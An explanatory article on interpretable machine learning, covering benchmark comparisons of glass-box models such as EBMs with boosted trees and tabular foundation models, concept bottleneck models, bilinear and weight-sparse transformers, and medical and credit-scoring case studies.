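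Billa and colleagues used many more datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, and tuned each method separately on each dataset, with up to 50 trials. Their results show how much accuracy depends on which interpretable method is used. They compared these methods only with each other, so the study can't settle whether black boxes are more accurate.

For numerical outcomes, the methods formed three tiers by average rank:

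1. EBMs came first.
2. Three methods shared second place: symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula; IGANN, a GAM built from neural networks; and a polynomial regression with the LASSO.
3. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest neighbours (predicting from the most similar cases) came last.

The polynomial regression is a linear model that includes products of features and powers of single features. It ranked in the second tier, which shows that these terms recover a good part of what linear models miss. But it kept far more terms than the ordinary linear models, and it was the second slowest to train among the methods whose running times were compared.

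Polynomial regression also performed less well when the test data differed from the training data. Billa and colleagues removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from training, for example the highest quarter, and tested the models on it. Polynomial regression and the decision trees dropped in the ranking, while EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN stayed at the top. The polynomial regression probably dropped because its squares and products keep growing outside the fitted range. Plain LASSO, which fits only straight lines, was more robust.

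The methods were hard to rank on yes-or-no outcomes. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes (a method that treats the features as independent within each class) was clearly the worst, but the results of the others overlapped. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict the difference in performance between pairs of methods from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how far it departs from a straight line. This worked fairly well for numerical outcomes and almost never for yes-or-no outcomes. They suspect that overlapping classes make the results depend on the details of each dataset. That fits the argument about noise, since a yes-or-no label carries less information than a number, so more models are about equally good.

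A method's results also depend on its settings. The developers of IGANN had found that it could outperform EBMs. Billa and colleagues got different results and attributed the difference to the earlier study's EBM settings, which allowed no pairwise interactions.

### TabArena in June 2025

*TabArena* compares glass boxes and black boxes directly. It examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. Many of the others were duplicates, came from images or text, had too few rows or had no real prediction task behind them. For each method, it tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, then combined the better versions into a weighted average, known as an ensemble. The EBM's own developers supplied its range of settings.

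The table shows selected results after tuning and ensembling. The win rates follow from the Elo formula.

| Method | Elo | Expected win rate against EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 83% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 80% | 8.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 71% | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1292 | – | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 37% | 14.9% |
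| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 10% | 30.6% |

On a typical dataset, the neural network beats the EBM about five times out of six, but by a much smaller margin than that win rate suggests. The EBM's improvability of 14.4% means that the best method's error is 0.856 times the EBM's, so the EBM's error is about 17% above the best. By the same calculation, RealMLP's error is about 7% above the best, XGBoost's 10% and the linear model's 44%. The EBM therefore has roughly 9% more error than RealMLP and 6% more than XGBoost. These are rough estimates, because averaging ratios generally gives a different result from dividing averages.

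For yes-or-no outcomes, the error in these TabArena figures is 1 minus the AUC. If the best method had an AUC of 0.900, typical values would be about 0.893 for RealMLP, 0.890 for XGBoost, 0.883 for the EBM and 0.856 for logistic regression. The difference of 0.007 between XGBoost and the EBM may be trivial for a doctor who wants to check the model's reasoning but valuable to a company that scores millions of transactions.

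The comparison with XGBoost is the most useful for judging how much accuracy a model loses when its interactions are limited to explicit pairs. Both models consist of boosted trees, but each XGBoost tree can combine many features. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the 6% is not due only to interactions among three or more features. Still, it suggests that such interactions usually add little accuracy on these datasets.

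Tuning accounts for much of the gap in Elo. With default settings, the EBM's rating was 1202, almost the same as LightGBM's 1206 and close to XGBoost's 1229. Tuning and ensembling added 90 points for the EBM, 217 for XGBoost and 326 for LightGBM. But one black box, CatBoost, was already well above the EBM with default settings, at 1432.

Ensembling can also make a glass box less transparent. For numerical outcomes, a weighted average of EBMs is still an additive model, since the curves for each feature can be averaged. For yes-or-no outcomes, averaging the predicted probabilities breaks this structure, because each EBM adds up its terms in log-odds. The EBM's best score may therefore come from a model that is harder to read than a single EBM. A single EBM with default settings had an improvability of 16.0%, compared with 14.4% for the ensemble, so the simpler version loses little accuracy.

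The linear row is a poor guide to linear models with crossed terms, because it covers ordinary linear and logistic regression without the bins and products an analyst might add to suit the problem. TabArena acknowledges that it didn't test feature engineering, the practice of building better inputs from the original ones, and that feature engineering could change the ranking. The benchmark therefore doesn't test this part of Rudin's argument.

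An average over 51 datasets is also a poor guide to which model will do best on a new one. RealMLP had the highest rating but came first on only one dataset, the same number as the tuned and ensembled EBM. TabPFNv2, an early tabular foundation model, came first on 11, even though it could run on only 33 of the 51 because it was limited to 10,000 training rows and 500 features.

### How foundation models changed the comparison in 2026

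Newer foundation models removed most of those limits. In September 2026, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 could handle a million rows. It also reported that every method in TabArena's top ten was either a tabular foundation model with default settings or a highly optimized system that tunes and combines models automatically.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on another foundation model, reproduces the full leaderboard from October 2026, which has 99 entries on the same 51 datasets. Elo ratings depend on which methods take part, so the ratings below can be compared with each other but not with those from 2025. The two foundation models in the table used default settings, and the other methods were tuned and ensembled.

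| Method | Elo | Expected win rate against EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| RealMLP | 1476 | 78% | 15.1% |
| XGBoost | 1359 | 65% | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The top 19 entries were all versions of tabular foundation models. RealMLP, the leader in June 2025, came 21st, and the EBM came 58th. The EBM still won 45% of its comparisons with the other 98 entries, many of which are different versions of the same method.

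The EBM's improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6% only because the best results had improved. Its error was now about 26% above the best and roughly 20% above Kumo-Tabular's, but only about 4% above XGBoost's. Glass boxes therefore remained close to boosted trees in accuracy, but both now trailed the foundation models.

This new gap is hard to attribute to explicit interactions, because XGBoost can also form interactions that nobody has listed, and it lost to the foundation models almost as clearly as the EBM did. Foundation models differ from XGBoost mainly in being trained on other tables, which may help them separate real patterns from chance ones when a table has only a few thousand rows. In principle, a model with explicit terms could benefit from such training too. For now, though, the most accurate models are black boxes, and their lead over EBMs is larger than the lead that boosted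 trees had.

Cheng and colleagues also give separate leaderboards for the 13 datasets with numerical outcomes and the 38 with classes to predict. The ratings imply that XGBoost beats the EBM 84% of the time on numerical outcomes, with about 6% less error, but only 59% of the time on classes, with 2% to 3% less error. The pattern is stronger for linear models, which the EBM is expected to beat 98% of the time on numerical outcomes and 79% on classes. As in the study by Billa and colleagues, the choice between these older methods matters less when the outcome is a class.

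On the classification datasets, the EBM's error was more than 20% above that of LimiX-2, the leading foundation model there. Similar accuracy across several methods doesn't prove that they have reached the limit set by noise. In the 2026 results, this new type of model captured structure that the others had missed.

### A glass box among 300 datasets

CoGA2M, the spline model that includes every pair of features, is a glass-box alternative to the EBM. In November 2026, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested it on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. It ranked 11th of 29 methods on the 100 datasets with numerical outcomes, 7th of 32 on the 120 with two classes, and 7th of 32 on the 80 with more than two.

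CoGA2M may be able to do better, because it ran with one fixed group of settings, whereas the benchmark had tuned its rivals. It also turned categories such as occupations into evenly spaced numbers, which suggests an order that doesn't exist. However, the rivals were those with published TALENT results, so the ranks don't show how CoGA2M compares with the latest foundation models. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 37 methods on TALENT and beats CatBoost, the strongest rival that isn't a foundation model, in 91% of comparisons.

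CoGA2M's ranks support Rudin's claim for the older black boxes. They don't measure whether a person can read a model with every possible pair of features, which has 435 surfaces when there are 30 features.

### When new data differ from the training data

Most of these comparisons split a table at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows. In practice, a model trained on one hospital's patients may be used on the next year's patients or at a different hospital. TabArena leaves out such tasks. Of the datasets that met its other criteria, 51 suited a random split and 68 did not.

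Several of the same researchers developed BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes these harder cases. In some, the test rows come from a later period than the training data, and in others they come from a group missing from the training data, such as a new country. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 came first overall, but that ordinary neural networks, when tuned and ensembled, were still ahead on datasets with later periods, new groups or more than 100,000 rows. Many of the datasets with later periods are also large. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals for later periods and new groups.

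The BeyondArena results that Cheng and colleagues reproduce cover 41 methods, none of which is an EBM or another GA2M. They do include linear models, which come closer to boosted trees than on TabArena. Based on their ratings, linear models would beat XGBoost 24% of the time on BeyondArena, compared with 11% in TabArena's October results. This difference may be due as much to the kinds of data as to how the data were split, because BeyondArena also contains very small tables and tables with many features.

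Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a glass-box model under a more artificial kind of shift. They started with 48 TALENT datasets with numerical features and outcomes. An evolutionary search looked for a connected region of the data that would be hard to predict from the remaining rows. They then trained on the remaining rows and tested on that region, which is like training a house price model on a city with one district removed and testing it on that district.

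The search produced usable splits for 40 datasets. The researchers compared CoGA2M only with LightGBM. They then aimed to exclude datasets on which both models failed under the shift, both still did very well, or neither had learned much even without the shift. This left 22 datasets. For each, they calculated how far each model's R² fell between the ordinary test and the shifted one. On the Miami house price dataset, for instance, CoGA2M's R² fell from 0.933 to 0.199 and LightGBM's from 0.929 to −0.256, which is worse than guessing the average.

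CoGA2M had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22 datasets. Its drop was smaller by 0.247 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. CoGA2M also had the higher R² under the shift on 16 of the 22. The two results can differ because a model that was less accurate before the shift can drop less and still predict worse after it.

The average is less reliable than the count because two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury data, contribute more than 60% of the total advantage. The median difference is only 0.12. Both models had a negative R² on laptop prices under the shift, so the paper's own rule should have excluded that dataset. Without it, the average advantage falls to 0.158.

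The exclusions also leave out CoGA2M's worst failures. On two datasets about computer activity, its R² under the shift was −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was between −5 and −6 on both. An R² of −232 means a squared error 233 times that of always predicting the average. The rule removed these datasets because both models had failed on them, but including them would have reversed the average result. CoGA2M usually handled the missing region better than LightGBM, but its failures could be far more severe.

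Dimitriadis and colleagues offer two reasons for the usual advantage. Smooth curves may continue sensibly across a gap in the data. A model built from functions of one or two features can also work with less complete data, because a combination of ten values may be missing from the data even when every pair of those values appears in it. The comparison with LightGBM can't separate these reasons, since LightGBM lacks both properties. EBMs are additive but consist of steps instead of smooth curves, so they may not share the advantage if smoothness is the main cause.

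## Images, text and learned features

The accuracy results on tables depend on columns that already mean something, such as age or the hour of the day, but photographs have no such columns. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. These form about 11.3 billion pairs, roughly 900 times as many as in Gisette, the widest dataset in the original GA2M experiments.

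Even with unlimited computing power, these terms would have no stable meaning. In a table of patients, the blood pressure column holds blood pressure in every row. In a collection of photographs, the red value at row 100, column 80 may belong to a cat's ear in one image and to the sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly can change what it belongs to. A shape function for that input could show only the average effect of redness at that spot on the prediction, and a heat map for two such inputs would be no clearer. Seet and colleagues point out that reordering the columns of a table loses no information, while the meaning of a pixel or word depends on its neighbours. In their view, this is why models that treat each feature separately stay competitive on tables.

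### Predicting from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A neural network first turns the image into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "hooked beak" or "white belly" for a bird. A second model predicts the species from these scores. The second model can be a glass box, such as a linear model with an interaction term for hooked beak and white belly. The neural network remains a black box, so a reader can check how the beak score affects the prediction but not how the network recognised the beak.

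Every training image needs labels for its concepts as well as its species. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to use these labels. Independent training fits the second model on the true concept labels. Sequential training fits it on the scores from the finished first network. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing a weighted sum of their errors.

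The loss in accuracy depends on the list of concepts. If two species share every concept on the list, the second model cannot legitimately distinguish them, however good the image network is. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the chosen concepts as the fundamental limit on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

In practice, the second model often uses information in the concept scores that goes beyond the concepts themselves, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the only concept is "black plumage", which is true of both crows and ravens. Joint training can lead the first network to give crows a score of 0.90 and ravens 0.95. Both scores correctly indicate black plumage, but a cutoff of 0.925 now separates the species perfectly. A reader would take 0.95 for the probability of black plumage, when it actually encodes the species. Leakage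 can also make an expert's corrections cause errors. If the expert sees that a crow is certainly black and raises its score from 0.90 to 1, the second model classifies it as a raven.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. A concept's score can contain more information about the outcome than the true concept would, or it can contain extra information about another concept. Some designs also have a deliberate bypass that gives the second model direct access to the image network's internal numbers.

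Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 would stop a model from passing extra information through their exact values, but it also discards uncertainty, such as whether a half-hidden beak has a given shape. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage is weaker with such binary concepts but still occurs. Concept embedding models are meant to recover accuracy by giving each concept a vector instead of a single score, but a vector can hold more hidden information.

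*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four model designs. Leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, concept embeddings 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108, each in a single training run. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts explain the prediction.

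### Phrases as ready-made interactions

Text is easier, because words already have meanings. A linear model can have one feature per word, equal to 1 if the word occurs, but it then adds the weights for "not" and "bad" separately. Giving the phrase "not bad" its own feature adds an interaction term that applies when the two words are adjacent.

Fitting a separate coefficient for each phrase is difficult because there are so many phrases. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases. In one of its datasets, on financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occur only once, which is far too little evidence to estimate a coefficient for each.

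The published version of the study, *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023), calls the resulting model Aug-Linear. It uses BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn each phrase into a vector φ of fixed length. The prediction is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ w · φ(phrase)

where the sum runs over the phrases in the text and w is one list of weights shared by all of them. Training the linear model means finding only w and β₀, however many phrases there are. BERT processes each phrase in isolation, so the rest of the sentence can't change a phrase's contribution.

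As in a factorization machine, training data on similar combinations helps estimate the coefficients of rare ones. But once training ends, the software computes w · φ for every phrase and stores the results as a dictionary of coefficients. BERT is then no longer needed, and an editor can change the coefficient of "not bad" without affecting any other phrase, which a factorization machine doesn't allow.

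In an Aug-Linear model of film reviews, "not" and "bad" each had a negative coefficient and "not bad" had a positive one. The model's coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary phrase model. Aug-Linear can also compute coefficients for phrases that were not in its training data. When it was trained on phrases of one and two words, its coefficients for three-word phrases had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary model trained directly on three-word phrases.

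The table gives the percentage of test cases that each model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary phrase model | Aug-Linear | BERT trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 75.0 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| SST2 film reviews | 82.8 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0 | 89.5 | 93.6 |
| Average | 83.0 | 87.7 | 92.9 |

Aug-Linear closes about half of the gap between the ordinary phrase model and BERT, but it makes 1.7 times as many errors as BERT. The gap to current language models is probably wider. Some of the loss in accuracy is avoidable. When Singh and colleagues used Aug-Linear for the half of cases where it was most confident, and BERT for the rest, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

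Phrases also miss interactions between distant words. The 2022 version of the study used text to predict the activity of small brain regions in a person listening to stories. Two regions seemed to respond strongly only when a word such as "me" or "you" appeared with "says", and these words may be far apart in a sentence. A decision tree that tested for each word anywhere in the text predicted the activity of these two regions better than the additive model.

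### A layer made of products

Images have no dictionary of phrases, and many useful patterns in text have no name. Predefined concepts also need labelled data and typically reduce accuracy. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) therefore changed the network's mathematical operations so that they could read the concepts it learns by itself.

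Many modern transformers contain layers that compute two sets of weighted sums of the same inputs, pass one set through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are learned weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, as in the cross layers of recommendation systems. Suppose that one output multiplies x₁ + 2x₂ by 3x₁ + x₂. The result is 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂². In general, output number a is

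g(x)ₐ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

This is an exact sum of pairwise products, and anyone can compute its coefficients from the weights alone. Unlike the output of a ReLU unit, it has no interactions above order two.

With 512 inputs, each output has 131,328 different coefficients, counting the squares. To shorten the list, Pearce and colleagues arrange the coefficients for one output in a symmetric matrix Q and compute its eigenvectors. These are patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, at right angles to one another, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. The output becomes

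Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Each term squares the input's match with one pattern and multiplies the result by λ. For the product x₁x₂, the two patterns are the sum and the difference of the features, as in the earlier construction of a product from two squares. The formula is exact when it includes every pattern, and the best approximation with fewer terms keeps the patterns whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

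Pearce and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, using a network with one bilinear layer. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large. The leading patterns for the digit 5 responded to its horizontal top stroke in different positions, while a pattern with a negative eigenvalue responded to an upward curve at the top right, which suggests a different digit. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained from different random starts had similar leading patterns, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means identical directions).

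The patterns were this clear only when the researchers added random noise to the training images. Without noise, some patterns concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. This revealed a real fault in the network, which the researchers used to build masks for the image's edge that caused misclassifications.

Transformers with about 30 million parameters, trained on short children's stories, had a log-loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a common choice in current models, after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336, because bilinear layers are quicker to compute. Converting an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters to bilinear layers by further training raised its loss by about 0.05, although the gap was still shrinking when training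 stopped. A readable algebraic form therefore reduces accuracy very little, at least in models of these sizes.

### An exact formula with unnamed factors

An interaction can be explicit in a model's formula and still be unreadable. In the bike-rental model, the joint term combines "hour" and "working day", which readers already understand. In a bilinear layer deep inside a language model, each factor is a direction, meaning a weighted sum of hundreds of unnamed internal numbers. Readers can see the exact coefficient for a pair of directions but can't tell from it what either direction represents.

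Without named features, even the number of interactions is arbitrary, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. The function x₁x₂ is an interaction between x₁ and x₂. If u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, the same function is (u² − v²)/4, a sum of one part that depends only on u and one that depends only on v, so by the splitting test u and v don't interact. Similarly, a bilinear output never has interactions when written in terms of its eigenvectors. If x₁ is age and x₂ is blood pressure, there is good reason to prefer the first description, because doctors measure both quantities and treat blood pressure. If x₁ and x₂ are internal directions, there is no reason to prefer either description until someone shows that one set of directions corresponds to recognisable concepts.

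Depth adds another problem because the formula is pairwise only in the inputs of its own layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies outputs of the first, so it can produce products of four original inputs. Six layers can produce products of 64, even without counting the attention layers.

For their language models, Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to express a layer's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers then name a direction by reading the texts in which it is most active. These names made one joint effect interpretable. An output direction that makes words such as "good" more likely after "not" was active only when an input for negation and an input for an expected negative word occurred together. Two eigenvectors reproduced its activity with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and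 colleagues chose this example because it was clear, and they warn that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning. Only the algebra is exact, since the names also depend on the autoencoder and the texts it was trained on.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a network's own units meaningful by removing most of the connections between them. Having few connections per unit makes it harder for a network to spread a concept across many units. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of nonzero weights shrank over training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

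Picking out the largest weights of an ordinary network would not have the same effect. A research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, measured how individual connections inside a trained transformer affect its loss. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so looking only at the largest can miss the ones that matter.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks. For each, they searched for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

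One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction. The position of the mark and its kind have a joint effect, and a person can name both factors.

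Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. They were right, and correctly predicting an unexpected failure is better evidence of understanding than a clear diagram. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's work to interpret each of three circuits by hand, even though they had chosen these circuits for their apparent simplicity. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve both, but were hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review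 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both problems. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones.

### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit that performs a task may not be what the full network uses. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication on three English-language tasks mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then applied the same search to a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the full network had no reason to contain one. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

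Another test used sentences with two names, in which the network had to predict the pronoun that matched the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose names had opposite genders. When both names had the same gender, the full network gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, while many of the circuits gave it almost none. Those circuits had apparently predicted whichever pronoun was opposite in gender to the second name. These results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. Drori also set the removed units to zero instead of their average value, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful.

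Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text while applying to no more than half of all positions. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much more readable, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description.

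### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons can be active at once instead of how many connections exist. Each wide layer in their small model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on a signal. To test how readable the neurons were, they had a language model describe a neuron from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use the description to guess which new examples would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for chance.

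A drawback is that the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a narrower ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, each of its neurons mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, which gives an idea of how much overlap the extra width removes. The sparse model was trained only on children's stories, so it is unclear whether the same width would be enough for a general language model.

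In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a trained network and approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two mostly zero matrices. Each unit between A and B then connects a few inputs to a few outputs. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, had a loss of 3.44 after they replaced all 48 weight matrices in its attention and intermediate layers and adjusted the nonzero values. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training that sparse model, not counting the text used to train GPT-2 itself.

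The method also works on a single matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than any weight-sparse transformer. But sparse connections don't show what each unit represents. Yan and colleagues inspected six of the units that mattered most when GPT-2 compared numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or named entities. Some units also affected one another through the network's nonlinear functions, so the researchers caution against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning.

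## Reading explicit terms compared with explaining a black box

Tracing a circuit in a sparse transformer is slow, but a reader can follow a whole prediction from a GA2M with named features by adding up a few terms.

### One prediction, term by term

Suppose a GA2M estimates the risk that a pneumonia patient will die from three features: age, body temperature and whether the patient has cancer. It also has a heat map for age and cancer together. For an 82-year-old with cancer and a temperature of 41.6 °C, the software looks up these numbers:

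| Term | Contribution in log-odds | Running total | Total as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10.0% |
| Age | +0.20 | −2.00 | 11.9% |
| Temperature | +1.00 | −1.00 | 26.9% |
| Cancer | +0.50 | −0.50 | 37.8% |
| Age and cancer together | −0.10 | −0.60 | 35.4% |

The prediction is 1/(1 + e^0.60), or 35.4%. The model does nothing else, so the table is the full computation rather than an explanation that another method produced afterwards. Readers can also use the table to calculate how a change in the inputs would affect the prediction. If a normal temperature contributes 0, the same patient without the fever has a total of −1.60 and a risk of 16.8%.

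The fever always adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by 2.7. Because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear, the fever adds 15 percentage points to the probability of death when counted third, as in the table, but nearly 19 when counted last.

Weld and Bansal define a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response.

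### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a real GA2M on this problem, aiming to identify low-risk patients who could be treated at home. Their data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% died. The model had a term for each of 46 features and ten pairwise terms. The table shows the AUC on 4,352 held-out patients.

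| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The test patients probably included only about 470 deaths, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The logistic regression used bins, such as age ranges, that medical experts had chosen. When the GA2M used the same bins, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so much of its lead came from learning its own curves. The table doesn't include a neural network, but one from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

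That network was never used on patients. In the same 1990s project, a program that learned readable rules had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average. But a model that helps decide whom to admit could use this pattern to send asthma patients home, without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

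The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew ways to remove that pattern, such as training without the asthma feature. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what similar patterns it might contain. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could change its coefficient.

The GA2M learned the asthma pattern too. Its curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is the same as for asthma, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. According to the AAAS conference presentation *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably also learned about chest pain and heart disease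 without anyone knowing.

A better accuracy test would not have caught any of this, because the test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients. A model therefore scores higher for predicting that asthma patients survive. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. Insurers only have to predict outcomes under the usual care, but doctors have to decide what care to give.

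### Editing terms

Caruana and colleagues describe how an editor can repair the asthma term, either by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one leaves the average log-odds unchanged, though the terms for correlated features can still contain part of the deleted pattern. Weld and Bansal suggest adding the missing information instead, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. After retraining, the asthma term would probably show a higher risk.

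Curves can also expose faults in the data. The curve for heart rate was high at very low and very high rates and flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute, which covers most healthy people. When Caruana and colleagues checked the data, they found no recorded values in that range. The dataset had coded normal or unmeasured heart rates as 0, and 91% of patients had that value.

Another kind of edit is a monotonic constraint, which requires a curve never to fall or never to rise. A lender might insist that a higher income never raises the predicted risk of default. Suppose the contributions for four equally common income ranges, from lowest to highest, are +0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.4. The rise from the second to the third breaks the rule, and replacing both with their average gives +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.4. Black-box models such as XGBoost can also enforce monotonic constraints during training, but a glass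 box's visible curve lets a person see where a constraint is needed and what it changed.

A constraint on one feature's curve doesn't apply to the pair terms that include that feature. If income also appears in a heat map with loan size, the total risk can still rise with income for some loans, even when the income curve itself never rises.

Heat maps are also easy to misread. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained an EBM on loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. Its separate curves for loan size and income made sense, with more risk for large loans and less for high incomes. The heat map for the two features together seemed to show the opposite, that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than those with low incomes and large loans. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that this interaction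 contradicts basic financial reasoning.

However, the heat map shows only a correction to the two curves. Suppose a high income contributes −0.5, a small loan −0.4 and their pair +0.2. The total is −0.7, so the model still rates this applicant as much safer than average. A reader has to add all three terms to judge whether the model's overall pattern is absurd. Including as many as nine pairs improved the model's predictions only slightly, raising the F1 score by at most 0.4%. This score combines the share of defaults caught with the share of warnings that are correct.

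### Stating reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons for the refusal. A GA2M computes an applicant's risk score by adding up its terms, so a lender can report the terms that raised the score most as the reasons. A pairwise term gives a joint reason, such as a loan that is large for the applicant's income.

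On the Lending Club data, the EBM had an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression, so stating reasons in this way did not reduce accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the models extensively, and the test loans were all more recent than the training loans.

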